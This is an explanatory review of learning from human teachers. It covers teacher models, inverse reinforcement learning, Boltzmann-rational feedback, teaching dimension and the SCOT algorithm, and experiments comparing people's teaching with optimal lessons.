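# Learning from Human Teachers: How Human Instruction Differs from Optimal Teaching, and What This Means for Learning Agents

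## What does a learner have to assume about its teacher?

Learning from human teachers is an area of machine learning in which a person supplies the information a machine needs to work out what to do. The person may sort photographs into categories, guide a robot arm through a movement, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Engineers use these methods when the goal is hard to write down. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) mentions cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks for which it is unclear what score a robot should maximise.

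Here the teacher is a person and the learner is a machine. The teacher knows the target, which may be a way of sorting things, a way of acting or a goal. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, which are the targets it can represent, and uses the teacher's data to rule some out or make some more probable than others. How strongly the data should change these hypotheses depends on where the data came from. People choose examples for reasons, overlook things and make mistakes, so every learner relies on some assumption about how its teacher produces data, even if its designers never stated one.

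### What a teacher can supply

The simplest input is a labelled example, an item together with its correct category. It suits targets that are ways of sorting things. Targets that concern action need a few more terms. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state of the world. A reward function is a numerical score over states or actions, and a good policy collects as much of it as possible over time. Designers usually build the reward out of features, which are measurable aspects of a situation. For a robot carrying a coffee cup across a cluttered table, an example from Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the features might include the tilt of the cup and its distance from a laptop. The reward is then a weighted sum:

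reward = w₁ × (feature 1) + w₂ × (feature 2) + …

To learn what the person wants is to find the weights.

A person can convey what they want in several ways. In a demonstration, the person performs the task. In a correction, the person improves on something the learner has just done, for example by pushing a robot's arm further from a laptop. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) separates the two by their starting point, since a correction responds to a particular flawed attempt and a demonstration does not. In an intervention, the person takes over from the learner or corrects it while it acts. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) counts interventions among the inputs that make the person more of a supervisor. In a comparison, the person chooses between two behaviours or two answers. Evaluative feedback is praise, punishment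 or a score for the learner's own behaviour. People can also tell the learner what they want in words.

### The threshold example

A problem with one unknown number is the easiest place to see how much the choice of data matters. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, credit this example to the computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta. Suppose a machine must learn the threshold, on a ripeness scale from 0 to 1, at which a plum is ready to pick. Every plum below the threshold is unripe, and every plum at or above it is ripe. The learner is consistent, meaning it always puts its threshold between the ripest plum labelled "unripe" and the least ripe plum labelled "ripe". The thresholds in that gap are its version space, the set of hypotheses that agree with everything it has seen.

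If the plums arrive at random, n of them lie about 1/n apart on average, and the gap around the true threshold shrinks at the same rate. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) calculate in *An Overview of Machine Teaching* that the learner therefore needs on the order of 1,000 examples to reach an error of 0.001.

A learner that picks its own questions does far better. It first asks about a plum of ripeness 0.5. If the answer is "ripe", the threshold lies in the lower half, so it next asks about 0.25, and so on. Each answer halves the gap, so after n questions it is 1/2ⁿ wide. Ten questions bring it to 1/1,024, just under the target.

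A teacher who already knows the threshold needs two examples. For a threshold of 0.3, the teacher can show an unripe plum at 0.29 and a ripe one at 0.31, and any learner whose estimate fits both examples will be within 0.01 of the true value. The teacher can increase the precision by moving the two examples closer together, without adding any. In computer science, the teaching dimension of a class is the minimum number of examples needed to teach its hardest target.

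Researchers care about who chooses the data because of the gap between 1,000 and two. But the figure of two is for a teacher who knows the target exactly, knows that the learner is consistent, and picks examples solely to narrow the version space. Cakmak and Thomaz point out that people's teaching is largely tuned to human learners, so there is little reason to expect it to be optimal for an arbitrary machine.

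### The teacher model

Now suppose the teacher shows only two plums, an unripe one at 0.2 and a ripe one at 0.6. A learner that treats them as random draws can conclude only that the threshold lies between them, with every value in between equally probable. Its best guess is the midpoint, 0.4, which could be off by as much as 0.2. A learner that assumes the teacher always places the pair evenly around the threshold concludes from the same plums that the threshold is exactly 0.4.

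If the teacher did place the pair that way, the second learner has finished, while the first is still asking for more plums. But if the teacher just picked up the nearest two, the second learner's number may be badly wrong, and because it is certain of that number, it has no reason to ask for more plums.

What separates these learners is their teacher model, the probability of the data given the target, written P(data | target). Bayes' rule turns it into a conclusion:

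P(target | data) ∝ P(data | target) × P(target)

The last term is the prior, the probability of each target before any data arrive. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the learner rescales the results to add up to one. For the learner that assumes random draws, P(data | target) is the same for every threshold between 0.2 and 0.6 and zero elsewhere. For the learner that assumes an evenly placed pair, it is zero except at 0.4. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) describes a learner by its prior and its likelihood, P(data | target). A teacher who knows both can predict how the learner will respond to any set of examples.

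Most machine learners are not designed with a teacher in mind. Zhu and colleagues noted in 2018 that the usual supervised learner treats its training data as independent random draws, even when someone has chosen the data carefully. This assumption is itself a model of the teacher, and in that case it is wrong.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

When the learner has to infer a goal, the same reasoning is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a high reward. The inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that explains it. A learner could instead copy the behaviour directly, which is called behaviour cloning, but a reward function can be more useful because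 the learner can use it to choose actions in situations that no demonstration covered. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is a 2024 Google Maps project, which inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

The difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour, or, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts it, the problem is ill-posed. Rawat and Rust describe a whole family of such rewards. Take any function h that gives each state a number, and change the reward r for taking action a in state s to

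r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which future reward loses value. What the change adds on entering a state it takes away again on leaving, so the best policy stays the same. An observer of that policy therefore cannot tell r from r′. The two can nevertheless recommend different actions once the environment changes, for instance when the robot moves to another kitchen. More data of the same kind do not cure this. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, show that even unlimited feedback within one environment leaves part of the reward undetermined.

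All this still assumes that the person acts well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption and split behaviour into a reward and a "planner", the process that turns the person's reward into actions, including all of the person's biases. A learner sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. Someone who carries a full cup of coffee very close to a laptop may not mind the risk and be acting sensibly, or may mind a great deal and be clumsy. The behaviour fits equally well with wanting to ruin the laptop and being very bad at it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

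"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify what they want. If we reverse both the reward and the planner in a sensible account of a person, we get someone who wants the opposite of what we thought and systematically does the opposite of what would achieve it. This reversed account predicts the same behaviour, and its description is hardly any longer. Some absurd accounts are simpler still, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. A learner therefore needs an assumption about how people's actions relate to their goals, and it cannot get that assumption from observing their behaviour.

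### The Boltzmann-rational model

The most common assumption is that people usually choose what is better for them, and are more likely to do so the more there is at stake. The Boltzmann-rational model makes this exact. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, it reads

P(choice | reward) ∝ exp(β × reward of the choice)

where the learner divides by the sum of the same expression over all the options, so that the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β (beta) expresses how consistent the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows without limit, the person always takes the best option, and each choice becomes a hard constraint: whatever the person picked must have at least as high a reward as everything the person passed over.

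An example with two options shows how β affects the learner's conclusions. A robot offers a person two routes for the coffee cup, a wide one that avoids the laptop and a short one that passes close to it. The learner starts with two equally probable hypotheses. Under "careful", the wide route is worth 1 and the short route 0, and under "hurried" the values are reversed. The person picks the wide route.

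With β = 0.1, a careful person would take the wide route with probability e^0.1 / (e^0.1 + 1), or about 0.525, and a hurried person with probability 0.475. Seeing that choice moves "careful" from 50% to only 52.5% under Bayes' rule, so the learner learns almost nothing. With β = 5, the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.007, and the same choice moves "careful" to 99.3%. When the rewards differ by 1, each choice multiplies the odds by e^β, which is about 1.1 for β = 0.1 and 148 for β = 5. A learner with β = 0.1 would need to see the person take the wide route fifty times in a row to become as sure as a learner with β = 5 is after one. But if the person pressed the wrong button, the learner with β = 5 becomes nearly certain of something false.

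Jeon and colleagues showed that the formula covers much more than explicit comparisons if the designer specifies which options the person had and which behaviour each option stands for.

| Input | Options open to the person | What the choice implies for a perfectly consistent person |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on offer | The chosen one has at least as high a reward |
| Demonstration | Every way of doing the task | No other way has a higher reward |
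| Correction | Every push the person could have given | No other push would have led to a better movement |
| Switching the robot off | Pressing the switch, or doing nothing | Stopping there is at least as good as carrying on |
| Praise or punishment | +1 or −1 | Praise: the behaviour was at least as good as the person expected |
| Instruction in words | Every instruction the person could have given | Behaviours that fit this instruction are at least as good, on average, as those that fit another |

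The learner often has to guess which options the teacher was choosing from. A demonstrator, for example, doesn't choose from an explicit list of all possible movements. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner that assumes the wrong set of options may infer the wrong reward.

The model remains standard. Larian and colleagues use it for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. It also underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that RLHF models the probability that a person prefers one answer as a logistic function of β times the difference in reward, and that developers typically fix a single β for all people and all questions. This treats every departure from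 a person's real preferences as random noise of the same strength, but real departures are often systematic. For example, people overvalue immediate rewards, and a learner that treats this as noise will mistake their impatience for a preference.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that any model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, because a complete model would have to answer most of the main questions in psychology. The practical question is therefore which errors a learner can tolerate.

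### Intention, features and reliability

A learner's model of its teacher contains assumptions about what the teacher intends, which features the teacher has in mind, and how reliably the teacher acts. Any of these assumptions can be wrong independently of the others.

Intention matters because someone who is only doing a task behaves differently from someone who is trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, imagine a robot that watches a person walk along a pavement and has to work out whether walking on the grass is also allowed. A literal teacher, who simply does the task well, would use the pavement half the time even if the grass were allowed, so a robot that starts from even odds should still assign a probability of one third to the grass being allowed. A pedagogic teacher, who chooses behaviour that will inform the learner, would have walked on the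 grass if it were allowed, so the robot can conclude from the same walk that it is not.

The Boltzmann formula also assumes that teacher and learner describe the world using the same features. If the robot with the coffee has no feature for distance from the laptop, no setting of its weights can express what the person wants, and it will use Bayes' rule to attribute the detour to a feature it does have, such as closeness to the edge of the table. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) distinguishes missing features, irrelevant features, and features at the wrong level of generality, as when the robot avoids laptops but the person meant all electronics.

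β stands for reliability, and a single number may be too crude. A person concentrating on keeping the cup upright may pay no attention to the laptop. Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature its own β, so the exponent in the formula becomes the sum β₁w₁ × (feature 1) + β₂w₂ × (feature 2) and so on. In each term, β and w appear only as a product. If the product for the laptop is close to zero, the person may not care about the laptop (w is near zero) or may care but not have been paying attention to it (β is near zero), and the demonstrations are equally probable either way.

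## How few examples would an optimal teacher need?

Two plums, one on each side of the threshold, are about as short as a lesson can be. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, gave a general definition of how short a lesson can get. They consider a class C of concepts, each of which labels every item as positive or negative. A list of labelled examples is a teaching sequence for a concept if that concept is the only one in the class that fits them all. The teaching dimension of the class is then

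TD(C) = max over concepts c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c)

This definition assumes only that the learner picks a concept that fits the examples. Goldman and Kearns wanted the lesson to work for every such learner, partly to prevent the teacher and learner from using a secret code. They could otherwise number the concepts and the items in advance and agree that showing item 12 means "concept 12". Every lesson would then be one example long, and lesson length would not measure the difficulty of the class.

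Because the teaching dimension describes the worst case, a single hard-to-teach concept can determine it. Suppose a box holds 100 switches, at most one of which is faulty. The teacher can teach that switch 37 is faulty by showing that switch alone, but has to show all 100 to teach that none is faulty, since any switch left out might be the faulty one. The teaching dimension is therefore 100, although each of the other 100 concepts takes only one example. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever the teaching dimension is as large as it can be, one less than the number of concepts, removing a single concept brings it down to one.

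The teaching dimension also sets a minimum number of questions for learners that choose their own. Once such a learner has identified the concept, its questions and their answers form a teaching sequence, so in the worst case it needs at least as many questions as an optimal teacher needs examples.

### Teaching a conjunction

A conjunction is a rule that requires several conditions at once, such as "pink and triangular". If items have n features and the rule depends on r of them, Goldman and Kearns show that the optimal teacher needs

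min(r + 2, n + 1)

examples. Their proof, for features with two possible values, is also a recipe for the lesson.

The teacher begins with a positive example. The learner now knows that, for each feature, the rule either requires the value just shown or ignores the feature. The teacher then shows another positive example that keeps the r relevant features and changes all the others. A feature that takes different values in two positive examples cannot be a condition, so this one example eliminates every irrelevant feature, however many there are. To prove that the other r features matter, the teacher shows, for each one, a negative example that differs from a positive one in that feature alone. Since nothing else has changed, that feature must be why the example is negative. The total is r + 2 examples. If all n features matter, the teacher can skip the second positive example, so the total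 is n + 1.

The lesson cannot be any shorter. The teacher needs a second positive example because, after only one, the learner might still believe that the rule requires every feature value of that example, and no negative example could refute this. The teacher also needs all r negative examples. If the learner has seen only r − 1, it can pick one true condition that each negative example violates and combine these conditions into a rule. That rule fits everything the learner has seen but lacks at least one of the r true conditions.

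Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, used this recipe as the standard for people who taught a robot called Simon. Simon had to learn the concept "house", a pink triangle on top of a square, from pairs of paper shapes. Each pair has six features: the colour, shape and size of the top piece and of the bottom piece. Three of them matter, so r = 3, n = 6 and the optimal lesson has five examples. One such lesson is:

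| Example | Label | What the learner can conclude | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pink triangle on large yellow square | House | Each of these six values is either required or irrelevant | 64 |
| Small pink triangle on small orange square | House | Neither size matters, nor does the bottom colour | 8 |
| Large green triangle on large yellow square | Not a house | The top must be pink | 4 |
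| Large pink circle on large yellow square | Not a house | The top must be a triangle | 2 |
| Large pink triangle on large yellow circle | Not a house | The bottom must be a square | 1 |

After the first example, each of six features has two possibilities, which gives 2⁶ = 64 hypotheses. The second example settles three features and leaves 2³ = 8. Each negative example then eliminates the half of the remaining hypotheses that do not require the feature being tested.

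Small departures from the recipe make the lesson longer. If the second house differs from the first only in the size of the top piece, 32 hypotheses remain instead of 8. If the first negative example changes both the colour and the shape of the top piece, the learner cannot tell which change mattered and can eliminate only the two hypotheses that require neither pink nor a triangle, leaving six of the eight.

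Learning from random examples would be far slower. Simon's 24 pieces can form 552 pairs, of which only 16 are houses, so a learner shown random pairs would need about 35, on average, to see its first house.

### Why the best lesson is hard to find

Conjunctions have enough structure that the teacher can write down the best lesson directly. For an arbitrary list of concepts, Goldman and Kearns show that finding the shortest lesson is the same problem as minimum set cover. In set cover, each set contains some of a collection of objects, and the task is to find the fewest sets that together include every object. In teaching, the objects are the wrong hypotheses. Each example corresponds to the set of wrong hypotheses it eliminates, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that eliminate them all.

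Set cover is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Goldman and Kearns show that teaching stays NP-hard even if each item is a positive example of at most three concepts.

A teacher can settle for a greedy method, which always picks the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong hypotheses. This is fast but can use more examples than necessary. Suppose the wrong hypotheses are numbered 1 to 6. One example eliminates 1, 2 and 3, a second eliminates 4, 5 and 6, and a third eliminates 2, 3, 4 and 5. The shortest lesson uses only the first two examples. The greedy teacher starts with the third because it eliminates four hypotheses, and then needs both of the others to eliminate 1 and 6.

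The greedy lesson can be longer than the shortest possible one, but the ratio of their lengths grows at most logarithmically with the number of hypotheses. With a million wrong hypotheses, the greedy lesson is at most about 15 times as long.

Finding the smallest set of examples is also hard when the learner copies the teacher's actions. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) shows that choosing these demonstrations is at least as hard as set cover. The greedy method again gives a nearly optimal lesson, within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of actions.

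### Choosing demonstrations for a learner that infers rewards

Demonstrations cannot single out one reward function, so Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the teacher an easier target. The inverse reinforcement learner only has to end up with some reward under which the teacher's policy is optimal. They call the set of all such rewards the policy's behavioural equivalence class. Apart from the useless case of a constant reward, any reward in this class leads the learner to act as well as the teacher.

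If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this set has a simple shape. Suppose action a is the best one in some state and b is an alternative. Let μ(a) be the list of feature totals that the agent can expect if it takes a and then follows the best policy, with later features discounted, and let μ(b) be the same list for b. The weights w must satisfy

w · μ(a) ≥ w · μ(b)

where the dot means multiplying each weight by the matching total and adding up the results. Each inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two and keeps one side, a half-space. The behavioural equivalence class is the region that lies in all of these half-spaces.

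Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of two rows and three columns. The agent wants to reach the top left cell, where the task ends. The cell next to it, in the middle of the top row, is grey, and all the others are white. From the top right cell, the agent can cut through the grey cell or take a detour along the bottom row, which is two steps longer. The best policy takes the detour. With a discount factor of 0.9, this choice implies that

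(1 + 0.9² + 0.9³) × w(white) ≥ w(grey), or 2.539 × w(white) ≥ w(grey)

The agent also heads for the exit instead of wandering, so w(white) cannot be positive. These two inequalities describe the policy completely. If a white cell has a reward of −1, a grey cell must have a reward of −2.539 or lower, or the detour would not be worth taking.

A single demonstration that starts in the top right cell is a complete lesson because it conveys both inequalities. A demonstration that starts directly below the grey cell is just as correct but much less informative. From there, the routes through and around the grey cell are equally long, so the learner learns only that grey is no better than white. It might conclude that grey has a cost of 1.5, and it would then go through the grey cell when starting from the top right.

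Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), Brown and Niekum's algorithm, finds the informative demonstrations automatically:

1. It computes the best policy for the true reward, and the expected feature totals for every action in every state.
2. It writes down the inequalities that define the behavioural equivalence class.
3. It removes the redundant ones, meaning those that already follow from the others.
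4. It generates candidate demonstrations from every possible starting state and records which inequalities each one conveys.
5. It picks the demonstration that conveys the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeats this until none are left.

In the small grid, it would pick the demonstration from the top right and stop.

Brown and Niekum tested SCOT on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features. It selected about 17 state-action pairs on average, in about a second, and a learner trained on them chose a wrong action in 0.7% of states. An earlier algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes, which estimates how much of the space of rewards is still possible, took almost three hours and selected only eight or nine pairs. These were too few, and the learner chose a wrong action in 19% of states.

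An optimal teacher is also a useful benchmark for learners that choose their own demonstrations. On 100 random grids, Brown and Niekum compared SCOT's demonstrations with those that learners requested. One learner requested demonstrations for the state where it was least certain of the right action, and in the long run it did no better than a learner that made random requests. Another requested them for the state where its current policy might lose the most. It came close to SCOT, which suggests that better requests could improve it only slightly.

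### Several kinds of feedback and several environments

SCOT uses only demonstrations and only one environment. Larian and colleagues removed both restrictions in 2026 and found that the best kind of feedback depends on how much of it the teacher can give.

With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most. A demonstration shows that the action chosen in each state it visits is at least as good as all the alternatives, so it provides many inequalities, while a comparison, correction or emergency stop provides only one. Demonstrations remained the most informative for every amount of feedback up to 20 pieces, though comparisons were nearly as informative by 15.

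The order changes with unlimited feedback. Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons then narrow down the reward more than any of the other three kinds of feedback. A comparison can rank any two behaviours, while a demonstration shows only that the best behaviour beats the rest. Emergency stops are the most limited, because each one concerns only the features that the robot meets on a single path.

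An environment's layout determines which trade-offs the teacher can show. If a kitchen contains no laptop, nothing the teacher does there will reveal how far from laptops the robot should keep its coffee. Larian and colleagues' algorithm, Hierarchical SCOT, therefore applies the greedy method twice, first to pick environments that together can reveal every inequality, and then to pick the feedback to give in them.

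They tested it on two kinds of simulated grid, one ordinary and one containing lava, with 50 layouts of each, and kept ten layouts aside to check whether the learned reward worked in new places. In the ordinary grids, learners taught this way acted perfectly in the new layouts, whichever type of feedback they received. In the lava grids, they acted almost perfectly. Learners that received the same amount of feedback spread at random over the layouts did worse in every case. The algorithm used only four or five ordinary grids when it taught by demonstration, and only 12 lava grids when it taught by emergency stops.

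These results describe an ideal teacher who knows the true reward and never makes mistakes. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

### When the teacher is wrong about the learner

Optimal lessons also depend on what the teacher knows about the learner. The five-example lesson for "house" works for every consistent learner, but a teacher who knows more about the learner can shorten it. Suppose the learner always adopts the most specific rule that fits. After the two houses, that rule is "pink triangle on a square", so the teacher can stop there. But if the teacher is wrong and the learner prefers the most general rule that fits, the same two examples will teach it that every object is a house.

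Zhu and colleagues give a numerical version of this problem. A teacher wants to convey the slope of a line through the origin, say 2. If the learner fits the line by ordinary least squares, one point on it, x = 1 and y = 2, is enough. Many learners instead use ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large slopes. With a penalty weight of 1, a ridge learner would infer a slope of 1 from that point. A teacher who knows this can show x = 1 and y = 4, which lies above the true line, and the learner will infer a slope of exactly 2. A least-squares learner would infer a slope of 4 from the same point.

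SCOT similarly assumes that the learner models the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational with an infinite β, which means the demonstrator always acts optimally. A learner that allows for mistakes would draw weaker conclusions from the same demonstrations.

*Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (Patil, Zhu and colleagues, 2014) tested how much a wrong model of the learner harms a machine's teaching of people. In the experiment, 600 people sorted lines into two categories that depended on length. Each person saw 20 training lines, then sorted 60 test lines without feedback. The machine teacher used a model in which a person compares a new line with remembered examples. In one version, fitted to data from an earlier experiment, the person retrieves only a few memories for each decision. In the other, memory is practically unlimited.

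The two versions predict very different error rates for the same training lines:

| Training lines | Limited memory | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread evenly outward from the boundary | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Two clusters close to the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random, with some misleading labels | 33.2% | 26.2% |

The lowest possible error for the unlimited learner is 21.6%, because the categories overlap. This learner does equally well with any of the three designed sets, including the one with two clusters close to the boundary, which resembles the optimal lesson for the plums. A learner with limited memory confuses similar examples near the boundary, so its best lesson uses clear cases far from it.

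People behaved more like the learner with limited memory. Those who trained on lines close to the boundary did worse than those who trained on random lines, even though some of the random lines had misleading labels. 97% of participants could tell the two closest lines apart, so poor eyesight does not explain this result. A lesson that is optimal for the wrong learner can therefore be worse than randomly chosen examples. The far clusters and the spread-out lines both led to better results than the other two sets but did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that the lesson designed for limited memory was the best.

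The problem grows when one teacher has several learners. Melo and Lopes (2021), in *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, show that a single demonstration may not teach them all, even if they share the same goal. In a simplified version of their example, two robots can collect a prize worth 1 in one step or a prize worth 2 in two steps, with a discount factor of 0.6. For a robot whose steps always succeed, the larger prize is worth 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 and the smaller one 0.6, so it should choose the larger. If the other robot's first step towards the larger prize succeeds only half the time, the expected delay reduces the value of that prize to about 0.51, so it should choose the smaller. A demonstration of either choice misleads one of the robots. Melo and Lopes propose teaching the group together while everyone benefits, then teaching each learner separately. In their simulations,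 this never took more effort than teaching them separately from the start.

A teacher who can watch the learner needs to know less about it in advance. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban et al., 2019) compared two machine teachers that chose each demonstration after observing the learner's current policy. One knew exactly how the learner would update its reward function, while the other did not and had only a noisy estimate of the current policy. In a driving simulator, the less informed teacher did almost as well as the other, and both taught much faster than a teacher that picked demonstrations at random. The less informed teacher still received its estimate directly, whereas a person would have to form one by watching the learner drive.

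## Do people choose the examples an optimal teacher would choose?

We can measure real teachers against the five-example lesson for "house". In 2010, Cakmak and Thomaz had 24 people teach this concept to the robot Simon, without advice on how to teach it. Each person placed two paper shapes in front of Simon and either told it whether the pair was a house or tested it by asking. Simon gave the answer supported by most of the hypotheses in its version space, or said "I don't know" if they were too divided. People stopped when they thought Simon had learned the concept or was no longer making progress.

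Only six people narrowed the version space down to the correct hypothesis. They needed 10.7 examples on average, about twice the optimum, and took 19 steps including their test questions. Fourteen people got Simon to classify every pair correctly, which can happen while several hypotheses remain, because the majority can be right even if some are wrong. That took about seven examples, while the optimal lesson needs only its two houses.

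Cakmak and Thomaz explain why so many people stopped too early. When few hypotheses are left, they give different answers for only a few pairs. Simon will therefore answer correctly on almost any pair the teacher tests, and it is hard to think of one of those few pairs that would reveal what Simon still doesn't know.

### Good positive examples, poor negative ones

Of the 24 people, 22 started with a house, as the optimal teacher does, and the overall mix of positive and negative examples was close to optimal. But people changed too little between one house and the next. The best second house changes all three irrelevant features and leaves only an eighth of the hypotheses. Only two people ever showed a house that informative, and most of the useful houses only halved the number of hypotheses.

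The negative examples were worse. Little more than a third were as informative as they could be. About half of the rest ruled out nothing new, and the other half changed several relevant features at once.

In a second experiment, 20 people taught a simulated Simon on a screen. They first taught "house" without advice and then "ice cream", a circle on top of a yellow triangle. Before the second concept, Cakmak and Thomaz asked ten of them to use as few examples and questions as possible and gave the other ten the optimal recipe, which included changing the relevant properties one by one in the negative examples.

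| Teachers | Identified the concept exactly | Examples this took | Got Simon to classify everything correctly | Hypotheses left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 8 of 20 | 9.9 | 18 of 20 | 2.1 |
| Asked to be efficient | 2 of 10 | 6.0 | 7 of 10 | 8.1 |
| Given the recipe | 3 of 10 | 7.0 | 9 of 10 | 2.0 |
| Optimal teacher | Always | 5 | Always | 1 |

People who tried to be efficient mostly just stopped sooner. Their examples were about as good as before, which suggests that the optimal strategy doesn't occur to people even when they have a reason to look for it.

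The recipe helped with the positive examples. Seven of the ten people followed that part correctly, and those who got Simon to classify everything correctly needed only three examples on average. They spent 18 seconds on each step instead of 10 but needed fewer steps, so Cakmak and Thomaz estimate the total time at 56 seconds, compared with 86 for people without advice.

Only one person in this group taught the concept in five examples. The others understood that a negative example should differ from an ice cream in one relevant property, but they then changed the same property again. For example, someone might show a circle on a green triangle, which proves that the triangle must be yellow, and then a circle on a pink triangle, which teaches Simon nothing new. Uninformative negative examples made up a third of this group's examples, compared with a fifth when people had no advice.

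### Starting far from the boundary

Teaching a threshold should be easier, since the best lesson is the two examples closest to it, one on each side. A teacher following curriculum learning, the practice of training a learner on easy cases before hard ones, would instead start with the examples furthest from the threshold. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, tested these two predictions by asking 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand.

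Each person first arranged photographs of objects along a ruler, from a building at one end to a toothbrush at the other, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. The labels showed where that person's boundary lay. The person then held up cards to a humanlike robot and told it the labels, using as few cards as seemed necessary. Unknown to the participants, the robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing.

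Nobody started at the boundary. Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with some other object. Most said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples. The average lesson had about eight cards, and Khan and colleagues sorted the lessons into three strategies:

- **Extreme** (14 people): start with clear cases of both kinds and move gradually towards the boundary.
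- **Linear** (14 people): work along the ruler in one direction.
- **Positive-only** (3 people): show only graspable objects.

The researchers let about half of the participants speak freely and the rest say only the two labels. All three people who used only positive examples were in the group that could speak freely. They explained to the robot why the objects were graspable, and may have felt that this made negative examples unnecessary.

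A learner that expected an optimal teacher could make a large error here. In the plum example, one learner assumed that its teacher always places two examples evenly around the threshold. If a person began with the least ripe and the ripest plums available, that learner would put the threshold exactly halfway between them, regardless of where it really was.

### Why easy examples might come first

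Khan and colleagues suggest that people start with clear cases because they think of objects as having many features. A toothbrush and a building differ in how graspable they are, but also in colour, age and price, and the robot might infer that any of these is the feature being taught.

In their mathematical version, each object has d features, each with a value from 0 to 1. Only the first feature matters, and its threshold is at 0.5. Each of the learner's hypotheses is a threshold on a single feature, and the learner picks at random from those that fit the examples. A hypothesis about the wrong feature gives the wrong answer half the time. Goldman and Kearns's optimal teacher minimizes only the number of examples in the whole lesson, but this teacher minimizes the learner's expected error after every step.

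Suppose the teacher begins with a positive example at a and a negative one at b on the relevant feature. Any threshold between b and a fits both, so the correct feature contributes hypotheses with a total width of a − b. Call the total width for all the other features c. The teacher pays no attention to those features, so the two examples have random values on them. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are a third apart on average, which makes c about (d − 1)/3. The learner's expected error is then

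error = [(½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

With ten features, c is about 3. If the teacher shows two examples right next to the threshold, a − b is almost zero, nearly all the remaining hypotheses concern the wrong feature, and the error is about 50%. If the teacher shows the two most extreme examples, a − b is 1, so a quarter of the remaining hypotheses concern the right feature. Many of these put the threshold in the wrong place, but the error still falls to about 44%. The minimum is at

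a = [√(c² + 2c) − c + 1] / 2, with b = 1 − a

which for c = 3 means examples at 0.94 and 0.06.

The best examples move inwards as the lesson goes on, because the irrelevant features drop out. An irrelevant feature can survive only if all the positive examples happen to lie on one side of all the negative ones, which quickly becomes unlikely. For ten features and typical values of c, the formulas give this lesson:

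| Examples shown, including this pair | Chance that a given irrelevant feature still fits | Best pair to show |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.06 and 0.94 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0.18 and 0.82 |
| 6 | 1/10 | 0.30 and 0.70 |
| 8 | 1/35 | 0.39 and 0.61 |

The participants closed in on the boundary at a similar pace. This is weak support for Khan and colleagues' account, because nobody knows how many features people had in mind, and the paper drew curves for several values of d. The account also doesn't explain why 17 of the 31 people used either the linear or the positive-only strategy.

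It does make a prediction that could have turned out false. If there are no irrelevant features, c is zero and the best first pair is right at the boundary. Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016), *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, used a task of this kind, in which people had to teach an imaginary robot that they would pay up to $19,000 for a car, on a scale from $10,000 to $30,000. They knew that the robot was looking for a price threshold, so they had no irrelevant features to rule out.

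Of the 38 people who chose their own examples without advice, 20 began with the optimal pair, $19,000 as acceptable and $19,001 as unacceptable. The increase from none of 31 fits the prediction, but the tasks also differed in other ways. The car instructions gave the exact threshold and stressed that even one dollar more was too much, whereas people may be unsure where graspability ends.

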